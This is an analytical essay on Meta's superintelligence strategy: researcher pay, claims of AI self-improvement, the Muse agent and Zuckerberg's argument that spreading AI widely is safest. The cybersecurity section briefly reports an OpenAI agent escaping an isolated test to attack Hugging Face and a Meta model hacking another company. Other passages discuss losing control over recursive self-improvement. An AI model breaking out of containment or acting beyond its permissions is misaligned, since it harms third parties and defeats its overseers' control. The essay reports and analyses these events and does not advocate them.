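2. No company would pay that for ordinary improvements to its products, so Zuckerberg must have expected a much larger prize.
3. He was paying for about four years of work, so he must have expected those years to decide who won it.
4. Therefore he expected superintelligence by about 2029.

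Zuckerberg partly encouraged this reading. He told Lessin that Meta should act as if superintelligence might be ready in two to three years, and that anyone who believed there was a chance of this would do "whatever it takes to build out the strongest team".

But when Lessin asked about the pay itself, Zuckerberg gave a different reason, saying the amount was "still quite small compared to the overall investment". This reason doesn't depend on when, or whether, superintelligence arrives. A researcher on $100 million over four years costs $25 million a year, about 0.035 per cent of Meta's 2025 capital expenditure of $72.2 billion. If better research made that spending 1 per cent more useful, the gain would be worth $722 million, enough to pay 28 such researchers for a year.

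Zuckerberg wanted up to 70 of these researchers. On the same terms, they would cost $1.75 billion a year, or about 2.4 per cent of capital expenditure.

These figures are favourable to Meta, because much of its computing power serves its apps rather than TBD Lab. Suppose only a tenth of the spending, $7.22 billion, supported the new team. The 70 researchers would then cost about 24 per cent of that amount, and a 1 per cent improvement would pay for fewer than three of them. They would need to make the computing power much more productive or bring in money some other way.

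Advertising is the other obvious way for Meta to recover the cost. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Meta earns roughly $252 billion a year from advertising. If better models raised that by 1 per cent, the extra $2.5 billion would exceed the cost of all 70 researchers, before other expenses. The analysts quoted by Fortune in August 2025 thought investors saw superintelligence mainly as a means to better products and more advertising. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, similarly compared the cost of researchers with Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that $100 million could be reasonable for an AI superstar.

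None of this shows that the recruits were worth the money. That depends on how much more a researcher paid $25 million a year adds than one paid $1 million would have, which nobody outside Meta can measure (and perhaps nobody inside can either). But the second premise is true only if ordinary improvements are worth too little to justify the pay, and for a company of Meta's size they could easily be worth enough.

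Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives two reasons why so much of the money goes to so few people, neither of which concerns when superintelligence will arrive. First, hundreds of millions of people use the same handful of models, so a small improvement by one researcher reaches all of them. Second, a laboratory can't replace one excellent researcher with ten decent ones, because all ten would need scarce chips for their experiments. The most popular musicians earn so much for the same two reasons.

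Meta reportedly doubled its offer to Deitke from $125 million to $250 million after he refused the first one. Zuckerberg's expected date for superintelligence is very unlikely to have changed much between the two offers, but Meta had learned that the first was too low. Because the price depended so heavily on bargaining, it can't be a precise measure of how soon Zuckerberg expected superintelligence.

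Another problem with the third premise is that four years is a common vesting period in the technology industry, so the length of the contracts probably reflects custom more than a forecast. If Zuckerberg had been confident that AI would soon take over AI research, he would have had some reason to prefer shorter contracts, to avoid promising to pay people for years when machines could do their work.

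The comparison with capital expenditure is circular if that spending was so large only because Zuckerberg expected superintelligence soon. This could be true, but the data centres would then be the main evidence of his beliefs, and the pay would add little.

### Catching up or expecting superintelligence

If the pay can be explained without an early date for superintelligence, the most obvious alternative is that Meta was behind and wanted to catch up. In *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Siegler accepted that the sums were small compared with the cost of the data centres, but pointed out that they were far above the going rate before Meta started bidding. He added that Meta had to bid because it was behind and did not employ most of the people it needed.

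The timing fits this explanation well. Zuckerberg sought Wang's advice within weeks of Llama 4's disappointing release, and the only deadline in the June memo was for reaching the frontier. The recruits' experience also fits, though anyone trying to build superintelligence would have wanted them too. Meta had no reasoning model, and it hired Bansal and Ren, who had helped create OpenAI's, and Rae, who had led work on reasoning for Google's Gemini 2.5.

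Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, seems to have judged the bet in the same terms. At the end of 2025, when Meta was considering a commitment that Zuckerberg later put at $100 billion or $200 billion, she took Wang aside several times to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, as Witman reported, that she told him the next model had to be good and that if it was, "we're great". A good model would have been enough to reassure her, even if superintelligence was still far off.

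Some evidence suggests that Zuckerberg's belief was sincere. When Lessin asked why he was hiring now, Zuckerberg answered that models were starting to improve themselves and did not mention Llama 4. He could have been trying to make a failure look better, but the attempt to buy Safe Superintelligence is stronger evidence. That company had no product and had promised not to release one before superintelligence, so it would have been an odd purchase for somebody who only wanted a better Llama. However, its founders were famous researchers, and Meta might have wanted them for that reason alone. The bid for Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, looks much more like an effort to improve Meta's products.

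The hiring pause counts slightly against an early date. A company that was sure it had two years to win such an important race would probably not stop hiring to plan its budget. But Meta exempted critical roles and had already filled many of the positions in a lab it wanted to keep small.

The two explanations are compatible, and Zuckerberg may well have wanted to catch up partly because he thought superintelligence was close. But the offers are only weak evidence that he thought so if catching up would have been a good enough reason to make them. To take invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he seriously expected superintelligence by 2028. Suppose also that the chance of his making these offers was 90 per cent if he expected it and 70 per cent if he was only trying to catch up. Learning of the offers should then raise the reader's estimate to about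 36 per cent.

Meta's hiring from now on should give better evidence of why it bid so much for researchers. In October 2026, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier with its latest Wonder* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company considers itself level with its rivals. If Meta was mainly paying to catch up, it should now become less willing to outbid everyone else, although it would still need competitive pay to keep the researchers it has. If Zuckerberg thinks the decisive years are just beginning, he has strong reason to keep bidding.

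## Superintelligence "in sight": the claim and the evidence of self-improvement

Zuckerberg's main public reason for building a new laboratory was that superintelligence was in sight. He said so three times between 30 June and 30 July 2025, and his evidence by the end of July was that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves. In a sense they had, but the examples he and Susan Li gave investors were of AI improving Meta's apps, which is very different from AI building better AI.

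### Three wordings in a month

In the June memo that Fortune published, Zuckerberg told staff that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". In Meta's public letter of 30 July, it was "now in sight". He used the phrase again with investors that afternoon, adding "we think" and defining superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, transcript, 2025).

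His stated reason also changed. In the memo he cited only the accelerating pace of AI progress, but he began the letter and the call with Meta's own systems improving themselves. He dated those improvements to "the last few months", so he had probably seen most of them when he wrote the memo. The memo already mentioned a growing number of agents that helped improve Meta's products and technology. The change from "coming into sight" to "now in sight" probably doesn't reflect anything Meta discovered in July.

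"In sight" also doesn't specify how far away superintelligence is. Zuckerberg was a little more specific when he took questions, saying Meta tells its staff to take superintelligence seriously because it will shape all of the company's systems over "a few years", though not necessarily in a quarter or two. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) reported this as superintelligence being likely years rather than quarters away. That is a reasonable reading, but Zuckerberg was talking about when AI would change Meta's systems, which could happen well before AI surpassed people in every way.

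He also used the word "superintelligence" more loosely in his answers than in his prepared remarks, referring to "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it". Later he said that five years earlier most people would have expected convincing holograms to arrive before superintelligence, but concluded that "really strong AI" would come first. These remarks are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that superintelligence in Meta's defined sense was in sight.

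### How much higher the new bar is

Zuckerberg's 2024 pledge set no threshold for general intelligence, so a system that was average at everything could have met it. Under the July 2025 definition, a superintelligent system must surpass people at everything.

A system can be very likely to surpass people at any particular ability and still be unlikely to surpass them at every one. Suppose that human intelligence consists of 50 separate abilities, and that a future system has a 95 per cent chance of surpassing people at each. If the chances were independent, the system would have only about an 8 per cent chance of surpassing people at all 50. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher.

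"Human intelligence" is vague too. Zuckerberg didn't say whether he meant the intelligence of an average person, of the best person in each field, or of everybody working together, as people do in science. The best person in each field seems the most natural reading given the word "surpasses", and it is the one used here.

By 2026 some observers thought the argument over definitions had become pointless. The economics blog Noahpinion declared that AGI or artificial superintelligence, whatever one calls it, "is certainly here". It accepted that people are still better than machines at some mental tasks, but noted that these advantages disappear almost as fast as anyone identifies them. Under Meta's definition, whether superintelligence has arrived depends on those remaining tasks.

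### The argument and its missing premise

The letter opens with an argument, which Zuckerberg repeated on the call:

1. Meta's AI systems have begun to improve themselves.
2. The improvement is slow for now, but undeniable.
3. Therefore developing superintelligence is in sight.

Zuckerberg implies that superintelligence is in sight because Meta's systems are improving themselves, but as it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Undeniable improvement doesn't show that a particular goal is within reach, just as a runner who takes a few seconds off her marathon time every month will still never finish one in an hour.

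Zuckerberg's claim also depends on the improvement compounding and spreading to every human ability. He hints at this only with the phrase "for now", which suggests that he expected the pace to pick up. It could also be that only half of this premise is true. AI might get better and better at programming without ever becoming a good judge of character, or it might improve at everything and then stall.

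On the call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which technical constraints Zuckerberg was most focused on. Zuckerberg named self-improvement as a very important area of research. He argued that a system meant to be smarter than people can't learn only from them, so it will need some way to improve itself. The argument is sensible and has a good precedent in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. But it shows only that superintelligence requires self-improvement, not that self-improvement is enough or that Meta had found the right kind.

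Zuckerberg's second reason for optimism doesn't depend on self-improvement. He told Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs that at each step so far, the fastest assumptions about AI progress had turned out to be the most accurate. This is more plausible as a claim about forecasts for the last few generations of models, and progress since the call has mostly supported it. It isn't true of older forecasts such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's prediction in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A good record for fast forecasts is a reason to expect more fast progress, but it doesn't show how much progress superintelligence needs.

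### What the "glimpses" were

Zuckerberg gave his clearest example in the same answer to Sheridan. Some Meta teams had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, which chooses what people see. He called this "fairly profound" but said it was happening "in low volume" and that he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

Li had described something similar in her prepared remarks, saying that Meta was using Llama to process bug reports so that it could find and fix recurring problems faster. Over ten months, reports about Facebook's feed and notifications in the United States and Canada had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. She also said that language models had improved ranking on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, and that this accounted for a meaningful share of the extra time people spent there.

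Meta reported more impressive gains on the call, but they are not evidence of self-improvement. Zuckerberg said that better recommendations had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 5 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent in one quarter. Li said that a new advertising model had raised conversions (purchases and other actions that follow an ad) by about 5 per cent on Instagram. Neither credited AI agents with these gains. Li attributed the advertising gain to more training capacity, more data and a longer history of what each person had looked at, all of which engineers can provide in the usual way.

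Zuckerberg's phrase "AI systems improving themselves" could cover at least three activities, with very different implications for superintelligence.

The Llama 4 agents tuned a product. They made the Facebook algorithm better at choosing videos but left Llama 4 itself unchanged. The algorithm is also an AI system, so one could fairly say that Meta's AI was improving Meta's AI. But a system that ranks videos can't write code or design the next language model, so these gains don't feed back into further self-improvement.

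AI can speed up engineers by working on bug reports, as Llama does, or by helping them write code. If some of those engineers are building the next model, it may arrive sooner. But people still choose what to try, and the tool can save them only the time they would have spent on the tasks it takes over.

An AI could do the research needed to build its successor. It would think of a better training method, write the code, run the experiment, judge the result and train a new model, which would then do the same job better. This is called recursive self-improvement. Of the three activities, only this one could plausibly produce the acceleration Zuckerberg hinted at, but neither he nor Li gave an example of it on the call.

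The same ambiguity appears in Zuckerberg's account of his own Muse assistant on the podcast episode *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Muse watches him practise mixed martial arts through cameras in his gym and coaches him between rounds. Its feedback was taking 30 seconds of a 60-second break, so he kept telling it to "optimize yourself". Muse writes its own code for processing the video, so it can respond by writing faster code. In an everyday sense, the assistant has improved itself. But the underlying model's weights have not changed, and the next Muse will not include anything this one worked out about video unless somebody at Meta adds it.

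Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked on the call how outsiders could tell whether Meta was on track. Zuckerberg said he would look at the quality of the people and the models, how quickly Meta's other AI systems were improving, and how much the best models contributed to that improvement. The last measure would be a good test of product tuning, but to detect recursive self-improvement Meta would need a different measure, such as how much of a new model's advantage came from ideas the old model had proposed and tested without help.

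The agents ran on Llama 4, the model whose poor reception had led Zuckerberg to seek a new laboratory. This counts in his favour, because if a model behind the frontier could already do useful work on the Facebook algorithm, a better one might be able to do the harder kinds of research.

### Ten cycles of improvement

Invented numbers can show how much depends on whether gains compound. Suppose Meta's AI has a score of 100 for its ability to do AI research, and the first cycle of self-improvement raises the score by 5 per cent. After that, the gains could go in three directions:

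- They stay at 5 per cent per cycle.
- Each gain is a fifth smaller than the one before (5 per cent, 4 per cent, 3.2 per cent and so on), because the AI finds the easy improvements first.
- Each gain is a quarter larger than the one before (5 per cent, 6.25 per cent, 7.8 per cent and so on), because a better AI finds better improvements.

| Gains | After 1 cycle | After 3 cycles | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles |
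|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 105 | 116 | 128 | 163 |
| Shrinking | 105 | 113 | 118 | 125 |
| Growing | 105 | 120 | 148 | 449 |

Now suppose that superintelligence requires a score of 400 and that Meta completes two cycles a year. With growing gains, Meta gets there in ten cycles, or five years. With constant gains, it takes 29 cycles, or fourteen and a half years. With shrinking gains, Meta never gets there, because the score levels off at about 128.

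After one cycle the three cases are identical, and "slow for now, but undeniable" would describe all of them. After three cycles the scores still range only from 113 to 120, and a change in the test could easily produce a gap of that size. Zuckerberg had seen only glimpses of self-improvement over a few months. That evidence could show that AI was of some help in improving AI, but not which row of the table Meta was in.

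There are decent arguments for growing gains. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher at once, and when it finds a better one it can replace them all overnight. The main counterargument is that research involves more than thinking. If a new generation of model takes ten months, with people spending six thinking and writing code and chips spending four running experiments, an AI that did all the thinking and coding instantly would cut the total to four months, making the process two and a half times as fast. A cleverer AI would bring no further gain unless it also found ways to learn more from fewer experiments. It probably would find some, but how many is perhaps the most important question about recursive self-improvement, and nothing said on the July call helps answer it.

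Zuckerberg's claim also depends on the gains spreading to every ability, and his examples are unrepresentative. The Facebook algorithm is an unusually good place for an agent to start, because Meta can test a change on some of its users and measure whether they spend more time on the app. Code is similar, since it either passes a test or fails. But the July letter promised a superintelligence that would help people be better friends. Nobody has a quick test for good advice about friendship, and an agent will find it hard to keep improving if it can't tell whether it has improved.

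Gains in one area sometimes carry over to others. Meta found that training Llama on code made it better at reasoning about other subjects. But under Meta's definition, a superintelligent AI must surpass people even in its weakest area. On a scale where people score 100, a system that scored 449 at AI research and 90 at judging character would not qualify.

*What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on AI and jobs, argues that even if a laboratory automated its own research, the rest of the world might be slow to follow. The talk takes recursive self-improvement seriously and accepts that this could break its framework, which treats AI as a normal technology. But it denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

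### LeCun's objection and the Riemann hypothesis

LeCun, who announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, has a more basic objection. He thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence however much anyone improves them, so the number of cycles does not matter. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun thinks this teaches it a great deal about language but very little about how the physical world behaves. A cat deciding whether to jump onto a shelf has some sense of what will happen if it does. LeCun calls this kind of understanding a world model, and thinks machines will have to learn it from video and other sensory data before they can plan well.

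Others see similar gaps. Kinas (2026) summarises eight interviews from that January with LeCun, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others. The summary lists continual learning, long-horizon planning, world models and robustness among the capabilities missing from today's systems, though the participants disagreed about whether larger models would supply them.

The best reply to LeCun came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many people considered it the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had found one. A proof also depends on a long chain of steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If language models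 could only rearrange what people had already written, or always failed in long arguments, Claude should have been of little use to Alpöge.

So the result is strong evidence against the broad claim that language models can't reason or discover anything new, but much weaker evidence against LeCun's narrower claim about the physical world. This is because mathematicians can write down everything relevant to the Riemann hypothesis in symbols and check a proof without interacting with the physical world. Alpöge also guided Claude through the work, at least at first. He wrote that Claude then "began to leave me in awe", as Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

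The narrower claim matters because Meta defines superintelligence as surpassing people in every way, which an AI with a poor grasp of the physical world would not do. But even if LeCun is right about what language models lack, they could still lead to superintelligence by becoming good enough at AI research to help invent the world-model systems he wants. To rule this out, he would have to show that AI research needs the abilities they lack. The Riemann proof makes that harder to believe than it was in July 2025.

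### Wang's warning

Wang, the head of MSL, drew a much stronger conclusion from the proof. In a post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", published on 22 November 2026, he wrote that models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. He thought the remaining obstacles were specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and "no longer intelligence". The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) adds that he expected AI to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, and to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics faster than people could keep up with.

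In July 2025 Zuckerberg had pointed to agents that improved the Facebook algorithm. Wang was now predicting that AI would do all the research for its successors, the kind of work Zuckerberg's argument had always depended on. Wang cited the previous two years of progress in coding, cybersecurity and agents as signs that models were becoming useful across many kinds of work, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). But his main evidence was the proof. He wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison.

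It is plausible but not certain that ability in mathematics will carry over to AI research. A mathematician working on the Riemann hypothesis knows exactly what would count as success, while an AI researcher often has to decide what is worth trying and then spend weeks of expensive computing time finding out whether it worked. Wang acknowledged much of this by listing experimentation among the obstacles. It is the obstacle most likely to make the gains from self-improvement shrink. Meta can improve an agent's access to code and chips by spending money and effort, but having a cleverer AI read the results won't make a six-week experiment finish in a day, although that AI might design a shorter one.

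Most of the public attention went to what Wang wrote about control. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than people in every field. Developers could avoid the first problem by constraining the process. The second is more awkward for Meta, because it applies however slowly or carefully anyone builds such a system. Meta's stated goal is AI that surpasses people in every way, and Wang did not explain how the company would stop at a safe margin.

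He criticised as "lazy thinking" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and the only remaining problem is building it safely, and he called on companies to depart from their default path. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He also thought that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. Like Zuckerberg's "decisive period", that timeframe refers to when people have to make choices, not to when superintelligence will arrive.

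The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to a count from The Next Web that Lichtenberg cites. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, called it madness, with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the laboratories from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings people needed before they reacted properly. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Giella reported. Calls to ban a product are a serious drawback to publicity for it, which weakens the accusation sometimes made against executives who warn about their own technology, that they are advertising it.

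Wang replied to Favreau that his warning was not unique, and that his point was that "this path is not inevitable". He defended Meta's record, saying it was investing more in safety every day and citing its decision to delay the launch of Muse for months. He also said Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

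This is Wang's account of Zuckerberg's position, not Zuckerberg's own reply to the post. Giella quoted an August essay in which Zuckerberg found it surprising that AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom". Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, had now added to that talk. Earlier, in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for "pacing" AI development. Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg had not joined them.

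Zuckerberg's preference for serving customers predates the argument about control. In July 2025 he told investors that a company building superintelligence should use all of its chips to serve its customers well. He was explaining why Meta would earn more that way than by renting out its data centres. On the same call he described self-improvement as fundamental to reaching superintelligence, so he presumably meant to leave some computing power for it.

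A limit set as a share of computing power also allows more self-improvement work as a company grows. Cheeky Pint put Meta's AI infrastructure at more than five gigawatts in October 2026. If "the vast majority" means 90 per cent, the remaining tenth is more than 500 megawatts, over three times the size of the big data centres Zuckerberg described to Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. Meta could keep to his rule and still run one of the largest self-improvement programmes in the world.

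## Personal superintelligence: the idea and the argument for it

Zuckerberg prefers to spend computing power on customers because he thinks everybody should have a superintelligence and direct it towards their own goals. In the July 2025 letter, he mostly described this idea as a product. By August 2026, he was also presenting it as the safest way to bring superintelligence into the world, a bolder claim that is much harder to defend.

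### The assistant in the July 2025 letter

After his opening claim about self-improvement, Zuckerberg used most of Meta's letter to describe an assistant that knows its user deeply, understands that person's goals and helps to achieve them. It would help people make things, have adventures, be better friends and become who they hope to be. He expected them to use it mainly through glasses, which can see and hear what the wearer does all day. If a woman met a new neighbour, an assistant in her glasses would hear the introduction and could remind her of the name a month later, while she would have to tell an assistant on her laptop about the meeting. Glasses also suit Meta because it sells them, whereas it relies on Apple's and Google's phones to run its apps.

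Zuckerberg contrasted this with the view of unnamed others in the industry, who he said want a central superintelligence to automate all valuable work while humanity lives "on a dole of its output". For example, a company's AI would do an accountant's job and she would receive a payment, whereas under Zuckerberg's approach she would have her own AI and might use it to start a business. He thought history supported his view, since 90 per cent of people were farmers 200 years ago and technology has freed most of their descendants to do other things.

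Futurism called the letter hazy and said Zuckerberg was trying to have it both ways. The letter was hazy in that it did not explain who would pay for the assistant, or what would happen when two people's assistants pursued conflicting goals.

### What the August 2026 essay added

Zuckerberg tried to answer both questions a year later. He first proposed three principles in a Wall Street Journal article on 28 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The principles were that individual empowerment is the source of prosperity, that invention is the main purpose of superintelligence, and that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. Two weeks later he expanded them into the 6,500-word *The Future is for Everyone*.

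In Meta's essay, the assistant has become an agent that works day and night on its user's health, career, finances, relationships and hobbies. Zuckerberg's daughter loves baking, so his agent plans recipes for the two of them each weekend, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. Zuckerberg also promises a tutor with a PhD in every subject, and a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information.

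The principle about invention starts from the limit on how many questions a person can ask in a day. An assistant that only answers questions about a relative's illness has little to do once the person runs out of questions, but one that can search for a drug to treat it could usefully work for months. Zuckerberg thinks there is no limit to the valuable things such an assistant might invent.

He uses the same idea to argue that people will keep their jobs. Computing power will always be finite, so using it for one task means giving up another. Suppose an AI could do an hour of bookkeeping with computing power that would earn $40 in drug discovery. Nobody would sell the AI's work for less than $40, so a human bookkeeper who charges $30 keeps the work.

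But if a better AI needs only a hundredth of the computing power to do the same bookkeeping, the $40 could fall to 40 cents. It would stay at $40 only if each unit of computing power also became a hundred times more valuable for discovering drugs, which requires that good discoveries don't get harder to find. Zuckerberg's optimism about jobs therefore depends heavily on his claim that useful inventions are unlimited.

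Zuckerberg proposes a free version for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want more computing power. He says the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. He doesn't give the auction's rules, but a common design shows how both could be true. For example, Meta might have three hours of computing power to sell and four bidders who each want one hour. A hedge fund bids $500, a law firm $300, a bakery $40 and a student $15. The three highest bidders each get an hour and pay $15, the highest losing bid.

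The price is low and the hours go to the highest bidders, but a bid depends on the bidder's wealth as well as on how useful the hour would be. The student may be looking for a treatment for a rare disease and have only $15. How equal people would be under Zuckerberg's plan depends largely on how much the free version lets them do, which he does not specify.

### Whether it has to be superintelligent

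Taken literally, a personal superintelligence has to meet Meta's definition and surpass people in every way. The word "personal" only adds that it knows one person and works for them. But Zuckerberg gave no definition or threshold in either the letter or the essay, and most of the uses he describes require much less than that. A tutor with a PhD in every subject would know more than any human, but the best people in each subject would still be ahead of it, and planning a weekend's baking requires even less ability.

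An AI can also be superintelligent without being personal, or personal without being superintelligent. A system that surpassed every scientist might have no information about the person using it. An assistant that had a record of its user's allergies, friends and budget could be extremely personal and still have worse judgement than a good secretary. Most people would probably be happier with the personal assistant for everyday errands.

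Zuckerberg can't easily drop the strict definition when he argues about safety. He thinks it would be dangerous for only one person to have a superintelligence, so everyone should have one. That concern doesn't apply to a slightly better shopping assistant. If Meta called such an assistant a personal superintelligence, it could declare its goal met without building the kind of system the argument is about. It makes more sense to hold the finished product to Meta's own definition and treat lesser assistants as steps towards it.

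### Muse as an early case

Meta launched Muse, the first of these agents, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) noted that Zuckerberg had promoted it in his essay as an important next step. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer with a browser in Meta's cloud. Users message it in the Muse app or on WhatsApp, and it can book travel, fill in forms or negotiate a bill, and keep working after they close the app.

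Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of a dinner party. Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu, and remember the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It asks before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

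*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from Zuckerberg's call with analysts that by 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Sales were so high in the first week that Meta had to get its payment partner, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

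Muse had over 11 million users by 9 November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). It reached Britain later that month amid concerns about what user data it might be accessing, according to *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* are less flattering. A few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, and just over 3 million gave it at least one instruction. If those figures come from roughly the same time as Zuckerberg's, about six in ten people who set up Muse did not use it in a given week. Muse still had a fast start for a new product, but its 2.5 million daily users were only about 0.07 per cent of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day, and it was available in just two countries.

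Muse fits the personal part of the idea quite well. It remembers what its user cares about, makes suggestions unprompted and works towards goals that take weeks, and Meta says it will come to glasses soon. But it is not superintelligent. Muse launched on Muse Spark, a model that preceded Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg calls Meta's first frontier model. By his account, then, the model Muse started out on did not match the best AI available, let alone outperform people at everything.

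Muse asks permission to spend money, but this doesn't count against it, since a sensible person would want to approve a genius's purchases too. However, ordinary human assistants also shop perfectly well, so Muse's popularity for shopping is not evidence of superhuman ability. Meta's description of Muse as "a first step" seems about right.

### The case for distributing power

Zuckerberg begins the safety argument in Meta's essay by observing that people want different things. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so in his view it could never be benevolent to everyone, however carefully it was designed. He prefers to let competing interests restrain each other, as democracies do. He argues that giving everyone a superintelligence would prevent anyone from using one to dominate the rest. He concludes that wide distribution is the safest course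 and that the most dangerous thing a laboratory could do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

A system can be benevolent without giving everyone what they want, which is impossible because people disagree. A good judge can treat both sides of a boundary dispute decently even though one of them loses the land. Much of the worry about superintelligence also concerns values that hardly anyone disputes, such as not killing people. Zuckerberg makes a stronger point when he asks who would settle the values people do dispute, and what would stop that person from abusing the position. Even Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, one of the harshest replies to the essay, agrees that concentrated AI power is terrifying.

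Competition would keep people safe only if they were about equally well equipped and someone under attack could use the same technology to defend themselves. The essay's examples meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Zuckerberg first imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everybody had such a lawyer, he expects justice to be fairer than it is today. Take a tenant with a good case against a landlord who can afford a much better lawyer. Today the landlord may well win. With equally brilliant lawyers on both sides, the difference in skill disappears and the merits of the case should decide it. (The courts might also have to deal with far more cases, since suing somebody would cost almost nothing.)

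This works partly because a court has a judge, fixed rules and a right of appeal. It also assumes that the two lawyers are equal. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that access is not power. That applies here because, under Zuckerberg's auction, the landlord could outbid the tenant for computing power and run a better agent. Meta could reply that extra computing power stops helping once both agents have found every relevant precedent. That is plausible for a dispute over a deposit but less so for a corporate lawsuit with ten million documents.

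His second example is cybersecurity. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everybody had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses first. Defenders have an advantage in the long run because a program has a limited number of flaws, its owner can search for them before releasing it, and a single repair protects every computer that installs it. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

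The transition is more dangerous, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and a hospital scanner might wait a year for the kind of update a phone may install overnight. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, and wants laboratories to help the government secure critical systems and to give it access to new models before training has finished, which would give defenders a head start.

He also mentions that the AI company Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair vulnerabilities after a security incident. But according to Platformer, the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published the essay days after one of Meta's own models hacked another company. A balance of power between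 people is a strange way to prevent attacks that no person ordered, though good defensive tools would help against those too.

### When attack is easier than defence

Biology is a much harder case for Zuckerberg's argument. A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people have to design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. If an engineered virus has infected 100 people and infections double every four days, more than 3 million people will have caught it after 60 days unless something slows it. Even if a superintelligence designs a perfect vaccine on the first day, it won't prevent those infections if factories and clinics need 60 days to get it to people. The victims would therefore gain little from having a superintelligence as capable as the attacker's.

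Wide distribution also increases the number of possible attackers. If only one person in ten million would release such a virus given the means, 3 billion users would include 300 such people. Defenders would have to stop all 300, some of whom might not care whether they survived. This differs from a court case, where a bad actor with a brilliant lawyer faces an equally brilliant opponent.

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to restrict dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He says society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear.

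His point about history is reassuring only if attacks have been rare mainly because few people want to carry them out. If they have been rare because few people have both the skill and the wish, giving everybody the skill removes much of the protection. The proposal to control materials is better, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs equipment and ingredients, and a few suppliers are easier to watch than billions of conversations.

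The weakest part of his argument is his readiness to adjust after harmful cases appear. Platformer complains that he never explains how his approach would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, likewise lists new weapons of mass destruction among the problems people can't always leave to future AI systems.

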